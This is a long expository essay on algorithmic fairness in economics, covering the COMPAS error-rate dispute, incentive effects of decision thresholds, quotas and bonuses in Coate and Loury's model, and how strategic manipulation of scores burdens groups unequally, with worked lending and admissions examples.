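If a court applies the same rule to everyone, and offenders in each group produce the same distribution of evidence, it convicts the same share of offenders in each group. The same goes for innocent people. Equal error rates therefore follow from the theorem, which does not assume them. ProPublica's standard in the COMPAS dispute is compatible with minimising crime, and Northpointe's generally is not.

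Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, depends on the base rate:

share of positive decisions that are correct = p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR]

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, this share is higher in the group with the higher base rate p, and it is equal across groups only if their base rates are equal.

A common posterior threshold fails for a related reason. At the crossing point, f^c(s) and f^i(s) are equal, so a guilty person and an innocent one are equally likely to produce that signal. The signal therefore doesn't change the court's estimate of guilt, and the posterior at the threshold equals the group's base rate. The crime-minimising court in effect convicts anyone who looks more likely to be guilty than the average member of their own group. Two groups have the same posterior threshold only when they have the same crime rate.

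In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2023) use a hiring test with three possible results to show how group-blindness relates to error rates. Only qualified workers can get the top result, only unqualified workers can get the bottom one, and both are equally likely to get an unclear one. Suppose the chance of a clear result is φ, and the employer hires everyone with the top result, nobody with the bottom one and a share d of those in between. Then the true positive rate is φ + d(1 − φ) and the false positive rate is d(1 − φ). Neither depends on the base rate, so the error rates match across men and women exactly when the employer uses the same d for both. Predictive parity, which means that the same share of hired men and hired women are qualified, requires different values. If φ is 0.6, 60% of women and 40% of men are qualified, and the employer hires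 every woman with an unclear result, parity requires it to hire only about a third of the men who have one.

The same test shows a limit to the incentive argument. The gap between the two rates is φ, whatever d is, so this employer could use sex to settle every unclear case without giving anyone less reason to become qualified. Jung and colleagues' result gives a unique threshold only when stronger signals always point more strongly to guilt, as they do with bell curves. When a large block of evidence is completely neutral, using group membership within that block doesn't weaken incentives, though it still makes the error rates unequal.

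### The lender commits to a threshold

By the theorem, the lender should commit to a signal threshold of 0.5, which gives borrowers the strongest incentive to prepare for the loan. The table compares the result with two alternatives. In the first, the lender uses the common posterior threshold of one half from the previous section, and its beliefs have settled. In the second, the lender sets separate thresholds so that the same share of approved borrowers in each group has prepared.

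| Rule | Group | Signal threshold | Prepare | Yes to prepared applicants | Yes to unprepared applicants | Approved borrowers who prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common signal threshold | A | 0.50 | 64% | 69% | 31% | 80% |
| Common signal threshold | B | 0.50 | 38% | 69% | 31% | 58% |
| Common posterior threshold | A | 0.11 | 60% | 81% | 46% | 72% |
| Common posterior threshold | B | nobody approved | 0% | 0% | 0% | no borrowers |
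| Predictive parity | A | −0.18 | 51% | 88% | 57% | 62% |
| Predictive parity | B | 1.05 | 33% | 48% | 15% | 62% |

More people in both groups prepare under the common signal threshold than under either alternative. The difference for group A is small because its posterior threshold had already settled fairly close to the crossing point. In group B, the commitment raises the share who prepare from zero to 38%.

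A lender can't get predictive parity just by being stricter with group B, because no threshold makes that group's borrowers as reliable as group A's. Being stricter screens out unprepared applicants, but it also shrinks the gap, so fewer people prepare and the pool gets worse. The share of group B's borrowers who prepared peaks at about 62%, at a threshold near 1.05, and then falls. The lender can equalize the groups only by making group A's borrowers less reliable, as in the last two rows. In this example, a lender has to weaken the incentive to prepare in at least one group to get predictive parity.

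### Three conditions and a diagnostic

Jung and colleagues name three conditions behind their conclusion:

1. People respond rationally to the decision rule, so that it affects base rates.
2. The decision-maker observes signals from every group at the same rate.
3. Once a person has chosen how to behave, the signal does not depend on their group.

They admit that the second and third are unlikely to hold exactly, and they extend the model to cover unequal policing and evidence that is noisier for one group.

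The first condition determines which situations the argument covers. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use a similar model and think it suits tax compliance, regulatory compliance and eligibility for benefits. They exclude cases where the behaviour is already fixed, such as a past criminal record or a medical diagnosis. The model fits pretrial detention badly for the same reason. A judge consults a risk score to prevent a future crime, but by then the defendant can no longer change the record behind the score. Knowing that such scores exist might have deterred some people earlier, but that effect is weaker and slower than the one in the model. The argument for a posterior threshold is strongest in such cases, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to.

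Even where people do respond, the theorem ranks the rules but does not measure the difference between them. That difference can be too small to matter, as in the earlier example where only a tenth of group B responded.

If people respond rationally to a rule whose error rates differ between groups, Jung and colleagues' result implies that either the rule is not the best one for encouraging good behaviour, or the second or third condition has failed. Such a failure would be a problem in itself, for example if police search one group more often than another. They therefore suggest treating unequal error rates as a reason to examine how the evidence reached the decision-maker, and warn that it may be premature to impose a statistical fairness constraint on the final rule. For COMPAS, this would mean looking at arrest patterns before adjusting the scores.

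Jung and colleagues think checking error rates would suit regulators too. The usual test for a common posterior threshold compares outcomes across groups among people who were only just approved. Jung and colleagues point out that regulators struggle to identify these people, partly because the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the file. Error rates cover everyone, so regulators don't have to identify the borderline cases.

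The check is hard to do in practice. To calculate a lender's true positive rate, a regulator has to know how many rejected applicants had prepared, but rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. Courts have the same problem because nobody reliably knows which acquitted people were guilty. Equal error rates also do not show that a rule is good. A lender that refuses everyone has the same error rates in every group and gives no one a reason to prepare.

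### Unequal base rates remain

Under the common signal threshold, the lender rewards preparation equally in both groups, but the share who prepare is still 26 percentage points lower in group B. Someone who cares how many people in each group end up with a loan or a clean record may reasonably ask what the commitment has done for group B beyond improving on a worse rule.

Supporters can reply that the lender's decision rule cannot do any better for group B, which already has the widest gap that any rule based on these signals can give, 0.383. The lender could equalise the base rates only by discouraging group A. If it raised group A's threshold to about 1.55, 38% of each group would prepare, and nobody in group B would be better off. Jung and colleagues prove a more general version. If the court can deter both groups equally well, equalising crime rates never gives less crime than equalising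 the gap. Equalising crime rates can give less crime only if the court can deter the group with more crime sufficiently better than the other.

A lender can also change the stakes. Penn and Patty start from rules with equal error rates, under which predictive parity holds only if base rates are equal, as the formula above implies. They prove that if one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, the same stakes for everyone can never make the base rates equal. In one of their examples, costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Half of the first group and 16% of the second have negative costs, meaning that they would comply without any reward. Raising the stakes to 1/Δ for the second group alone brings its compliance rate up to 50% as well.

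The outcome is different when one group's costs are higher in some parts of the distribution and lower in others. If the first group's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, equal stakes of 2/Δ bring both groups to 84% compliance, which Penn and Patty call lifting up. But if the second group's costs centre on −1, the two distributions match only at a negative cost. Common stakes can then equalise the groups only by punishing compliance, which takes both down to 16%.

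In the lender example, group B's costs are higher throughout but never exceed 1, so everyone would prepare if the loan were worth about 2.6 times as much to every applicant. Raising its value that far would first widen the gap between the groups. At about 1.6 times the original value, all of group A would prepare but only 60% of group B. It would be much cheaper to make the loan worth about 1.67 times as much to group B alone, such as through a lower interest rate. Then 64% of both groups would prepare, the error rates would stay equal, and 80% of approved borrowers in each group would have prepared. The lender would still ignore group membership when deciding who got a loan, but would use it to set the terms.

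The theorem still holds despite the objection, but it assumes a great deal. Jung and colleagues treat the differences in costs as given. A court that ignores group membership neither adds to existing differences nor reduces them. Jung and colleagues also cite a 1977 model by Glenn Loury in which a difference between groups may persist even after decision-makers stop discriminating. Loury used the model to argue that affirmative action may be necessary.

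## The case for treating groups differently on purpose

When both groups face the same signal threshold, fewer people still prepare in group B than in group A. Some economists and computer scientists think decision-makers should treat the groups differently on purpose until that gap closes.

The case for treating groups differently depends on why the gap between them exists. Sometimes the groups are alike, but one is stuck in a worse position. In *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*, Foster and Vohra (1992) model employers and two classes of workers who differ only in their labels. Employers discriminate in one equilibrium and not in another. Foster and Vohra argue for affirmative action on the grounds that moving to the equilibrium without discrimination would make some people better off and nobody worse off. No single employer can bring about the move, but a rule that binds all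 of them might.

In other cases the groups start out unequal, as in Loury's 1977 model and in the lender example, where preparing costs more in group B. Treating the groups the same then carries the inequality into their outcomes. The cause of the gap also affects how long help has to last. A group that is stuck but doesn't face higher costs may need only temporary help, while a group with higher costs may need help for as long as they stay higher.

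### Requiring equal shares

Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could enforce group-blind decisions, because it would see who got the better job but not the test results. They therefore study a quota that requires every employer to promote the same share of workers from group B, which employers think is less qualified, as from group W.

An employer bound by the quota behaves as if it paid a tax on each W worker it promoted and received a subsidy for each B worker. If B workers are a tenth of the workforce, the subsidy is nine times the tax, so the employer adjusts mostly by lowering the standard for B workers.

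Whether this removes the stereotype depends on how workers respond. If an employer applies the standard s to a group, and the group's members respond to it, the share it promotes is

share promoted = FPR(s) + F(w · Δ(s)) · Δ(s)

where F(w · Δ(s)) is the share who qualify. A stricter standard keeps more people out. But if the standard starts below the crossing point, where the gap Δ is largest, raising it also persuades more people to qualify, which pushes the share promoted back up.

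Suppose the first effect is always the larger one, so that the share promoted falls whenever the standard rises. Two groups with the same costs can then have equal shares promoted only if they face the same standard. They qualify at the same rate, employers come to see them as equally capable, and the regulator can drop the quota without anything changing. Coate and Loury's rough rule is that this will happen if the test gives little information about who is qualified, or if qualifying looks like a poor investment to the average worker even when incentives are strongest. They warn that employers might reach equal beliefs by thinking less of W workers instead of more of B workers.

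The lender example shows both possibilities. Suppose the lender must approve equal shares of both groups, and group B is so small that the lender leaves group A's threshold at 0.11, which approves 67% of group A. To approve 67% of group B, it has to lower that group's threshold to about −0.19. At that threshold, the gap is 0.31, so 31% of group B prepare. Nobody in group B would prepare without the requirement, but 38% would under a common signal threshold of 0.5.

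If the regulator drops the requirement, the share of group B that prepares falls back to zero, because group B has no other equilibrium. A temporary requirement is enough if group B's maximum cost of preparing is 0.9 instead of 1. About 35% then prepare under the requirement. After it ends, the share rises to 38% and stays there, because it started above the threshold of roughly 27%.

The size of group B matters too. If group B were as large as group A, and the lender believed that nobody in group B had prepared, it would expect to lose 1 on each loan to group B and gain less than 1 on each loan to group A. It could comply most cheaply by lending to nobody, and then nobody in either group would prepare.

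### The patronizing equilibrium

Coate and Loury's best-known result is that a quota can worsen employers' opinion of the B group. Their example uses a test with three outcomes. Qualified workers pass 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30%. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20%. Workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose the better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, W workers are 95% of the workforce, and an employer gains 2 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one. Coate and Loury's result holds for these numbers.

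The employer promotes workers whose probability of being qualified, given their result, is at least 60%, so the decision is uncertain only for unclear results. If workers expect to be promoted with an unclear result, qualifying raises their chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% qualify. A worker with an unclear result is then 66% likely to be qualified, so the employer promotes them. If workers expect to be rejected with an unclear result, qualifying raises their chance from 0% to 70%, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% qualify. A worker with an unclear result is then 59% likely to be qualified, so the employer rejects them. Employers could therefore promote W workers with unclear results and reject B workers with the same results.

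The regulator then imposes the quota. The employer first promotes B workers with unclear results, but this doesn't raise B's share enough. It must then either promote some B workers who failed the test or reject some W workers with unclear results. It loses 3 for each failed B worker it promotes and only 0.28 on average for each unclear W worker it rejects. But because there are 19 W workers for every B worker, it would lose more in total by closing the gap by rejecting W workers, so it promotes some B workers who failed.

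B workers notice that failing no longer rules them out, so fewer of them qualify. The employer then has to promote more of those who fail, which weakens the incentive again. The share of B workers who qualify falls from 49% to 48% after one round of adjustment, then gradually settles at 44%.

| | Group W | Group B before the quota | Group B under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify | 56% | 49% | 44% |
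| Promoted after an unclear result | all | none | all |
| Promoted after failing | none | none | 21% |
| Promoted overall | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| Promoted workers who are qualified | 86% | 100% | 68% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The employer lowers the bar for B workers because it has a low opinion of them, and this makes the opinion true. The quota also has to be permanent, because with 44% of B workers qualified, an employer without the quota would go back to rejecting unclear results. Equal treatment, with 56% of both groups qualified, would also satisfy the quota, but it is unstable in this example because if B's share slips slightly below 56%, it keeps falling.

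B workers benefit from this, because nearly twice as many get the better job and fewer invest in qualifying. But employers lose, the group's reputation suffers, and some B workers are worse off than they would have been if their group had moved to 56% without a quota. Coate and Loury prove that patronizing equilibria are not limited to three-result tests. They can arise whenever the share promoted rises with the standard over some range below the crossing point, provided the payoffs are suitable and the B group is small enough.

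Even a modest quota can widen a skill gap that reflects a real difference in how hard it is for each group to acquire skills. Suppose it is harder for B workers, and both groups already face standards below the crossing point. To promote more B workers, the employer lowers a standard that is already too low to encourage effort. Raising the standard for W workers brings it closer to the level that most encourages effort. The promotion gap narrows, but the skill gap grows. If both standards start above the crossing point, the same quota narrows both gaps.

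### Paying people to advance

Coate and Loury prefer paying a bonus to B workers who get the better job over imposing a quota. The bonus requires no more information than a quota, since the regulator only has to see who was promoted. It raises the payoff from getting the better job, so more B workers qualify at any standard, and employers respond by lowering the standard for that group. A large enough bonus eliminates the bad equilibrium, and the regulator can then phase the bonus out. If the bonus is too small, employers return to their old beliefs when it ends.

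In the three-result example, a bonus that raised the value of the job from 0.7 to 0.72 for B workers would be enough to get employers to accept their unclear results. While employers still rejected those results, 0.72 × 0.7 = 50.4% of B workers would qualify, just over the 50% at which employers start to accept them. The share would then rise to 58%. When the bonus ended, it would drop to 56%, the same as for W workers, and employers would have no reason to change back. The bonus can be this small only because the example starts so close to the tipping point.

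Paying employers for each B worker they promote is riskier. A small payment would also work here, but one larger than 3 would make it profitable to promote every B worker, qualified or not, so nobody in the group would have a reason to qualify. It matters who receives the subsidy in this model because equal-pay laws keep wages in each job the same for both groups, so wages can't adjust as they would in an ordinary market.

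A bonus for advancement cannot help a group that employers never promote, because nobody works towards a reward they have no chance of getting. Group B is in this position in the lender example when the lender uses the posterior threshold. Coate and Loury conclude that a quota seems to be the only way to make progress in such cases, because it forces employers to accept some members of the group.

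### Different rewards for the same decision

Penn and Patty (2026) use a similar idea to reconcile equal error rates with predictive parity. Their two-stage design allows groups to differ in both their costs and the reliability of the evidence about them.

In an invented example, a tax office pays a rebate to people it judges to have kept proper records. It approves people whose evidence is above a cut-off, which includes 80% of group X members who kept proper records and 20% of those who didn't. For group Y the evidence is noisier, and the figures are 60% and 40%. In the first stage, the office equalises the two groups' error rates by partly randomising its decisions about group X. If it approves two thirds of the people above the cut-off and one third of those below, group X's rates also become 60% and 40%. Penn and Patty's proof uses a similar randomisation.

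The second stage sets the rebate for each group. The cost of keeping proper records is spread evenly from £0 to £200 in group X and from £0 to £400 in group Y. The gap is now 0.2 in both groups, so a rebate of £500 makes proper records worth £100 to a member of group X, and half the group keep them. Group Y needs a rebate of £1,000 to reach one half. The base rates and error rates now match across the groups, and the equal error rates meet ProPublica's standard. As a result, 60% of approved people in each group have kept proper records, which meets Northpointe's standard.

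The drawback is that two people who get the same favourable decision receive different amounts because of their group. The first stage also raises the rebate that group X needs. With its original gap of 0.6, group X would have reached the same compliance with a rebate of only about £167. Penn and Patty say they chose their construction because it was easy to analyse, and they don't recommend it for any particular use.

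They add two criteria to equal error rates and predictive parity. Equal stakes means that the same decision has the same consequences in every group. Aligned incentives means that no group complies less than it would if the decision carried no reward or penalty. They prove that equal error rates, predictive parity and aligned incentives can always hold together if stakes may differ between groups. All four criteria can hold only if, for some cost of zero or more, the same share of each group has costs at or below it. A common reward can then bring both groups to that point.

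As the previous section explained, a common reward cannot do this when one group's costs are higher throughout. Where the two groups' cost distributions do meet, small changes in costs usually move the meeting point without removing it. But an institution would have to know a good deal about people's private costs to find that point, and the reward needed to reach it might be very expensive.

### Steering with several criteria

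Another way to equalise base rates is to keep the reward the same and change what the rule rewards in each group. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, study an employer whose hiring policy shapes the skills people acquire. They judge fairness by the long-run result, after workers have responded, and aim for equal shares of productive workers in both groups, along with equal hiring and error rates and predictive parity.

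An employer that hires on a single score cannot both close the skill gap between two groups and keep their error rates equal if one group starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve. Closing the gap would require different thresholds for the two groups, but equal error rates require the same threshold.

An employer that looks at many skills has more freedom if workers can improve only some of them through training. It can put more weight on trainable skills for the group that needs a stronger reason to train, then adjust the weights on the other skills until the groups' error rates match. The second adjustment doesn't affect anyone's decision to train, because those skills cannot be trained. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many such policies exist when there are enough skills of both kinds. The proof assumes that skills are normally distributed, that the cost of effort rises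 with its square, and that the groups differ either in starting skills or in costs. In a simulation where the groups differed in both, a policy computed this way came close to meeting all the goals, but did not meet them exactly for workers outside the data used to choose it.

Somerstep and colleagues present this as reform without unequal treatment, which is true of the group averages they measure. But because the employer weighs interview results differently by group, an individual can be turned down with the same results that would get someone in the other group hired. Their approach also conflicts with Jung and colleagues' advice to use only information that people can affect, since it relies on fixed traits to balance the error rates.

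Penn and Patty vary the reward by group while keeping error rates equal. Somerstep and colleagues instead vary the decision rule and give every group the same reward. In both papers, overcoming a disadvantage that affects the whole group requires some group-dependent policy.

### When firms must invest too

In Coate and Loury's model, workers need to know only what standard employers will use. In practice, people also wonder how an employer will treat them once hired. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer 2018) models firms that can pay to make a workplace suit a particular group, for instance by offering flexible hours. Workers see a noisy signal of whether a firm has done so, then decide whether to apply.

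Pessimism among either employers or workers can keep a group out. Craig and Fryer imagine that employers stopped discriminating as soon as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 became law, but that black workers still expected hostility and so did not acquire skills. Employers would have met few qualified black applicants and lowered their opinion of the group. In the paper's simplest numerical example, all workers and firms eventually invest if more than a third of each group invests at the start, and none do if both shares start below a third.

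Several remedies work less well in this model:

- A rule requiring equal rates of job offers does nothing for a group whose members don't apply. It can also make firms less willing to attract them, because each extra applicant may become someone the firm has to hire at a loss.
- A quota on actual hires does force firms to act, but if no minority workers apply, a firm can comply only by hiring nobody.
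- A large wage subsidy persuades people to apply to every firm, so firms no longer win applicants by improving their workplaces.

Small groups also face a disadvantage unrelated to beliefs. If adapting a workplace costs the same however many people benefit, firms have less reason to do it for a small group.

Craig and Fryer therefore propose supporting both sides at once through a policy they call investment insurance. The government offers to hire any worker it believes has become qualified but employers have turned down, and it gives firms a similar guarantee for their investments. If the government sees the same test results as employers and applies the standard that the favoured group faces, the guarantee to workers costs nothing, because workers respond by qualifying, employers revise their beliefs, and employers then hire everyone the government would have hired. If the government's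 information is noisier, it has to pay some people. When the groups differ in size, it also has to subsidise investment permanently.

Craig and Fryer find some support in job training. In randomised evaluations of Year Up and Per Scholas, two American programmes that involve employers closely, participants earned about 30% more on average than people in the control groups. The average gain across 207 other programmes was 9.3%. But Craig and Fryer picked these two programmes because they had been unusually successful, and the two differ from others in many ways besides employers' involvement. Craig and Fryer call the evidence preliminary and incomplete, which seems right.

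### Objections and replies

Critics of quotas have other arguments besides the patronizing equilibrium. Fang and Moro describe a model by Moro and Norman in which firms compete on wages. In the model, a quota causes members of the disadvantaged group who stay in the simpler job to earn less than they produce, and the group as a whole can end up worse off. Fang and Moro also describe Malaysia's policy, from 1970, of reserving relatively well-paid public jobs for Malays. The wage gap between Malays and Chinese had been narrowing, and the policy seems to have reversed the trend. Fang and Norman explain the reversal with a model in which public employers hire without regard to skill, so people with privileged access to those jobs have less reason to acquire skills. One country's experience cannot show that this explanation is right, and an ordinary hiring quota is less extreme, since employers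 can still choose the best candidates in each group.

Supporters of quotas can reply that the perverse results depend on the models' assumptions. According to Craig and Fryer, Altonji and Blank showed that patronizing equilibria disappear if workers can choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. In a companion paper, Coate and Loury modeled employers who are also prejudiced and found that raising targets gradually may work better than demanding equal shares at once. In Chung's model of role models, which Fang and Moro cover, seeing one member of a group succeed can persuade others that effort pays. The best argument for a quota remains the case of a group that nobody hires, where bonuses have no effect. Laboratory and field tests can show how often real quotas weaken effort.

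A group with higher costs may need bonuses permanently, and bonuses alone do nothing for a group stuck with no one preparing. A regulator could combine them with a temporary quota. If a loan were worth 1.67 times as much to group B, its members would respond to any threshold as group A's do. The quota would then only have to raise the share who prepare above 14%, after which the share would rise to 60% without the quota. The loan's extra value would have to remain after the quota ended.

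Group-specific stakes are harder to defend as fair to individuals. In the tax office example, someone whose record-keeping costs £150 would find it worthwhile in group Y but not in group X. Penn and Patty reply that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, as with means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. But those consequences depend on each person's own income, whereas group membership is only a rough guide to a person's costs. The comparison would be closer if the office scaled the rebate to something it could observe about each person. Penn and Patty leave open whether different stakes are ever the right remedy. They also note that institutions can change stakes more easily than people's private costs, although subsidising the cost of meeting a rule is another option.

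Steering requires more knowledge from the decision-maker than the other reasons for treating groups differently. An employer that misjudges how people will respond could treat individuals differently and still miss its goal. Somerstep and colleagues accept that the employer must know the long-term effects of its policy, and suggest developing better ways to estimate them. A defender could add that every hiring rule affects what people learn, whether or not the employer has measured the effect. That is a good reason to collect the data, but it does little to justify acting on a poor estimate.

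Investment insurance requires the government to judge both workers' skills and firms' workplaces. Craig and Fryer think administrative data are becoming rich enough for this, and in their model a noisy signal makes the policy more expensive but does not stop it from working. But the signals would have to stay informative once payments depended on them, and the model assumes that workers and firms can change them only by investing.

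## When people game the rule and some groups pay more to do it

Much of the case for a group-blind rule depends on the assumption, also made in the lender example, that people can raise their signals only by preparing. But many people game the rule instead, and gaming is often easier for some groups than for others. Families with money can pay for test coaching or a second attempt at the exam. The same score then reflects different levels of preparation in different groups. This breaks the third condition behind Jung and colleagues' theorem, that the signal should not depend on group once people have chosen how to behave.

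### Who gets in when gaming costs differ

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) extends Hardt and colleagues' game to two groups. In that game, people see the rule and then decide whether to alter their features. Raising a score from x to y costs c_A(y) − c_A(x) in group A and c_B(y) − c_B(x) in group B, and the same increase never costs less in group B. Cost here means more than money, since the same fee is a bigger sacrifice for a poorer family.

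Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, so nobody spends more than 1 to get it. The decision-maker wants to accept people whose original scores were at least τ_A in group A or τ_B in group B. It must use one rule for everyone because, as Hu and colleagues point out, decision-makers can rarely set separate policies by group, especially for legally protected groups.

If only group A applied, the decision-maker could avoid mistakes altogether. A candidate who starts exactly at τ_A will spend up to 1, which takes her to the score σ_A where

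c_A(σ_A) = c_A(τ_A) + 1

With the cut-off at σ_A, every qualified member of group A can reach it and no unqualified member finds it worthwhile. The same reasoning gives σ_B for group B. The cut-off for group B is lower because it is not worthwhile for its members to move as far, and because Hu and colleagues assume that τ_B is no higher than τ_A. A cut-off below σ_B admits unqualified people from both groups, and one above σ_A rejects qualified people from both, so the best single cut-off lies in the range from σ_B to σ_A. Within that range, the only possible mistakes are admitting unqualified members of group A and rejecting qualified members of group B.

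In a hypothetical example, a college admits students on one exam score between 0 and 100, and a student in either group is qualified if she would score at least 50 without coaching. Coaching raises her score but teaches her nothing else. A place is worth 1, and each extra point costs 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B, so a student will buy at most 20 points in group A and at most 10 in group B. The groups are the same size, and scores before coaching are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in each.

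| Cut-off | Unqualified, admitted (A) | Unqualified, admitted (B) | Qualified, rejected (B) | Cost to qualified students (A) | Cost to qualified students (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10% | none | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10% | none | none | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 5% | none | 5% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 70 | none | none | 10% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 70 for A, 60 for B | none | none | none | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each percentage is a share of all the group's applicants, so the 10% in the fourth row is a fifth of group B's qualified students. The table has no column for qualified group A students who miss out, because none do at any of these cut-offs. The last two columns give the average amount a qualified student would have to spend to get in.

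Every cut-off from 60 to 70 produces 5 mistakes per 100 applicants. If group A were the larger group, the college would make the fewest mistakes at 70, and every mistake would be turning away a qualified student from group B. Hu and colleagues show that the best cut-off also depends on how the cost of each extra point changes as scores rise. When the groups are equally large, scores are evenly spread and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the best cut-off is the one that suits group A if each extra point costs more than the last, and the one that suits group B if each costs less. Coaching probably gets more expensive as scores rise, which would favour the cut-off that suits group A.

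Colleges usually look at more than one number. When costs are linear, candidates spend their money on whichever feature earns the most credit per dollar, and Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible rule still makes the same two kinds of mistakes.

Only the rule in the last row of the table makes no mistakes, and it requires the college to know each student's group. A score of 62 means that a student in group B would have scored at least 52 without coaching, but a student in group A might have scored as low as 42. Here the accuracy argument for using group membership and the argument for treating groups differently on purpose both support an easier cut-off for group B. In the lender example, the accuracy argument led to a harder one because the lender used group membership to guess how many people had prepared, whereas the college uses it to work out how much coaching contributed to a score.

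A college that won't or can't use group membership could look for evidence that is harder to improve through coaching, or ask applicants how many times they took the exam. Either would address the cause of the unequal errors, although better-off families may quickly find a way around the second.

### What qualified people have to spend

Counting mistakes leaves out the money that successful applicants waste. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this waste with what they call the social burden, which is the average of the smallest amount each qualified person would have to spend for the rule to accept her:

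social burden = average over qualified people of the minimum cost of acceptance

The last two columns of the table show social burden, which counts what a person would need to spend to reach the cut-off, even if she would refuse to spend it. A qualified student in group B who starts at 50 and faces a cut-off of 65 would need to spend 1.5. That is more than the place is worth, so she stays out, but the 1.5 is still included in the average. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it does not assume that people respond optimally, an assumption they doubt.

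They then compare the institution's accuracy with the burden on qualified applicants. An institution that ignores gaming accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. One that expects gaming can improve its accuracy by raising the cut-off, but only up to a point, after which accuracy falls. The burden never falls as the cut-off rises, so any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also places a greater burden on qualified applicants.

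Milli and colleagues also define a social gap, the burden on the disadvantaged group minus the burden on the other. If both groups' qualified members have the same features, but every change costs κ times as much in the disadvantaged group, then

social gap = (κ − 1) × burden on the advantaged group

In the college example κ is 2, so the gap equals the burden on group A, and it grows from 0.05 at a cut-off of 60 to 0.20 at 70. A gap also opens when costs are equal if the evidence makes qualified members of one group look worse. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application. Such errors suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful non-native speaker makes them too, so she has to do more to reach the cut-off.

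Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, rescaled from 0 to 100. A lender typically requires about 58 on this scale for its best rates. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white ones. Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount and calculated the social gap for every possible cut-off. The gap grew with the cut-off whatever the cost per point, and it grew faster when they made points more expensive for black borrowers. The difference in scores comes from real, though old, data. The costs are assumed, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not how large the burden is for anyone.

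Whether the gap grows also depends on the measure. If researchers instead assume that people respond optimally and count their net gains, the disadvantaged group still does no better than the other, but the gap need not widen as the cut-off rises. Equal admission rates do not guarantee equal burdens. With separate cut-offs of 70 and 60, the college admits half of each group, yet qualified students in group A now bear twice the burden, on average, of those in group B.

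These findings complicate the case for committing to a rule. When people can only game, the most accurate rule burdens applicants more than any other rule the institution would sensibly commit to. Milli and colleagues show that if neither side moves first, the institution can settle on that cut-off or on one of a range of lower ones, which burden applicants less. A college could also spare applicants some coaching by committing to a cut-off somewhat below the most accurate one, but it would then have to accept a few more unqualified students.

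### When a subsidy helps only the college

Hu and colleagues show that when coaching costs group B more, paying for some of group B's coaching can leave both groups worse off.

Suppose the college starts with a cut-off of 60 and then offers to pay half of every group B student's coaching. An extra point now costs 0.05 in both groups, and everyone is willing to buy up to 20 points. The college can raise its cut-off to 70 and make no mistakes, but no student in either group gains. A qualified group B student who starts at 55 used to buy 5 points for 0.50 and now buys 15 for 0.75. Another who starts at 65 used to get in without coaching and now pays 0.25. In group A, students who start between 40 and 50 lose their places, and those who start between 50 and 70 pay more.

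The college makes 5 fewer mistakes per 100 applicants, and its subsidies add up to the value of 5 places. It benefits overall if avoiding one mistake is worth more to it than a place is worth to a student.

The harm comes from the higher cut-off. If the cut-off had already been 70, the same subsidy would have helped group B a good deal. A student who starts at 55 would have gained a place, at a cost of 0.75, and one who starts at 65 would have paid 0.25 instead of 0.50.

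In Hu and colleagues' example, costs are curved and scores run from 0 to 1. Without a subsidy, the best cut-off is 0.398, which makes no mistakes about group B. When the decision-maker can subsidise, it pays about 44% of group B's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546. Qualified members of group B who start between 0.3 and 0.348 are now shut out, and one who starts at 0.35 has to pay about 0.99, up from 0.47. In a second example, rejecting a qualified person counts as twice as bad as admitting an unqualified one. The subsidy still hurts both groups, but the harm is barely noticeable because the subsidy covers only 0.6% of costs and moves the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.552. The theorem proves that the harm is possible, and these examples suggest that its size varies greatly.

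They also prove that in some cases everyone would prefer gaming to be impossible. The college example is close to such a case. If nobody could buy points, the college would set its cut-off at 50 and make no mistakes, and students in each group would get an average payoff of 0.50. With coaching and a cut-off of 65, the averages are 0.45 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

A decision-maker can avoid the paradox by offering the subsidy and keeping its old rule. In the college example, the cut-off stays at 60 while group B's students buy up to 20 points, so the college admits unqualified students who start between 40 and 50 from group B as well as group A. Since the college could eliminate its mistakes by raising the cut-off, students have some reason to doubt that it will keep it at 60.

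Paying people to improve can still help. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (2022) describes how a subsidy can persuade people to take actions that raise their actual skill, which can improve overall skill levels and narrow the differences between groups. The bonuses in Coate and Loury's model also work this way. Anyone who wants to subsidize a disadvantaged group therefore needs to know whether the money will raise skill or only scores, and a test preparation course may do some of both.

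### Cheating pays when preparing pays

Hu and Milli assume that people know exactly how far each expense will move their score. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, model cheating that is more like hiring a stranger to sit an exam, where the cost is fixed in advance and the resulting score is uncertain. An unqualified person who cheats gets a signal drawn from the same distribution as a qualified person's, so her chance of a yes rises from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. Her gain is therefore the incentive gap, which also measures the reward for preparing. The cut-off that gives people the most reason to prepare, where the two signal distributions cross, also gives them the most reason to cheat. This complicates Jung and colleagues' recommendation to commit to that cut-off. The recommendation still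 holds if cheating costs enough or is easy enough to catch, but the theorem doesn't address cheating.

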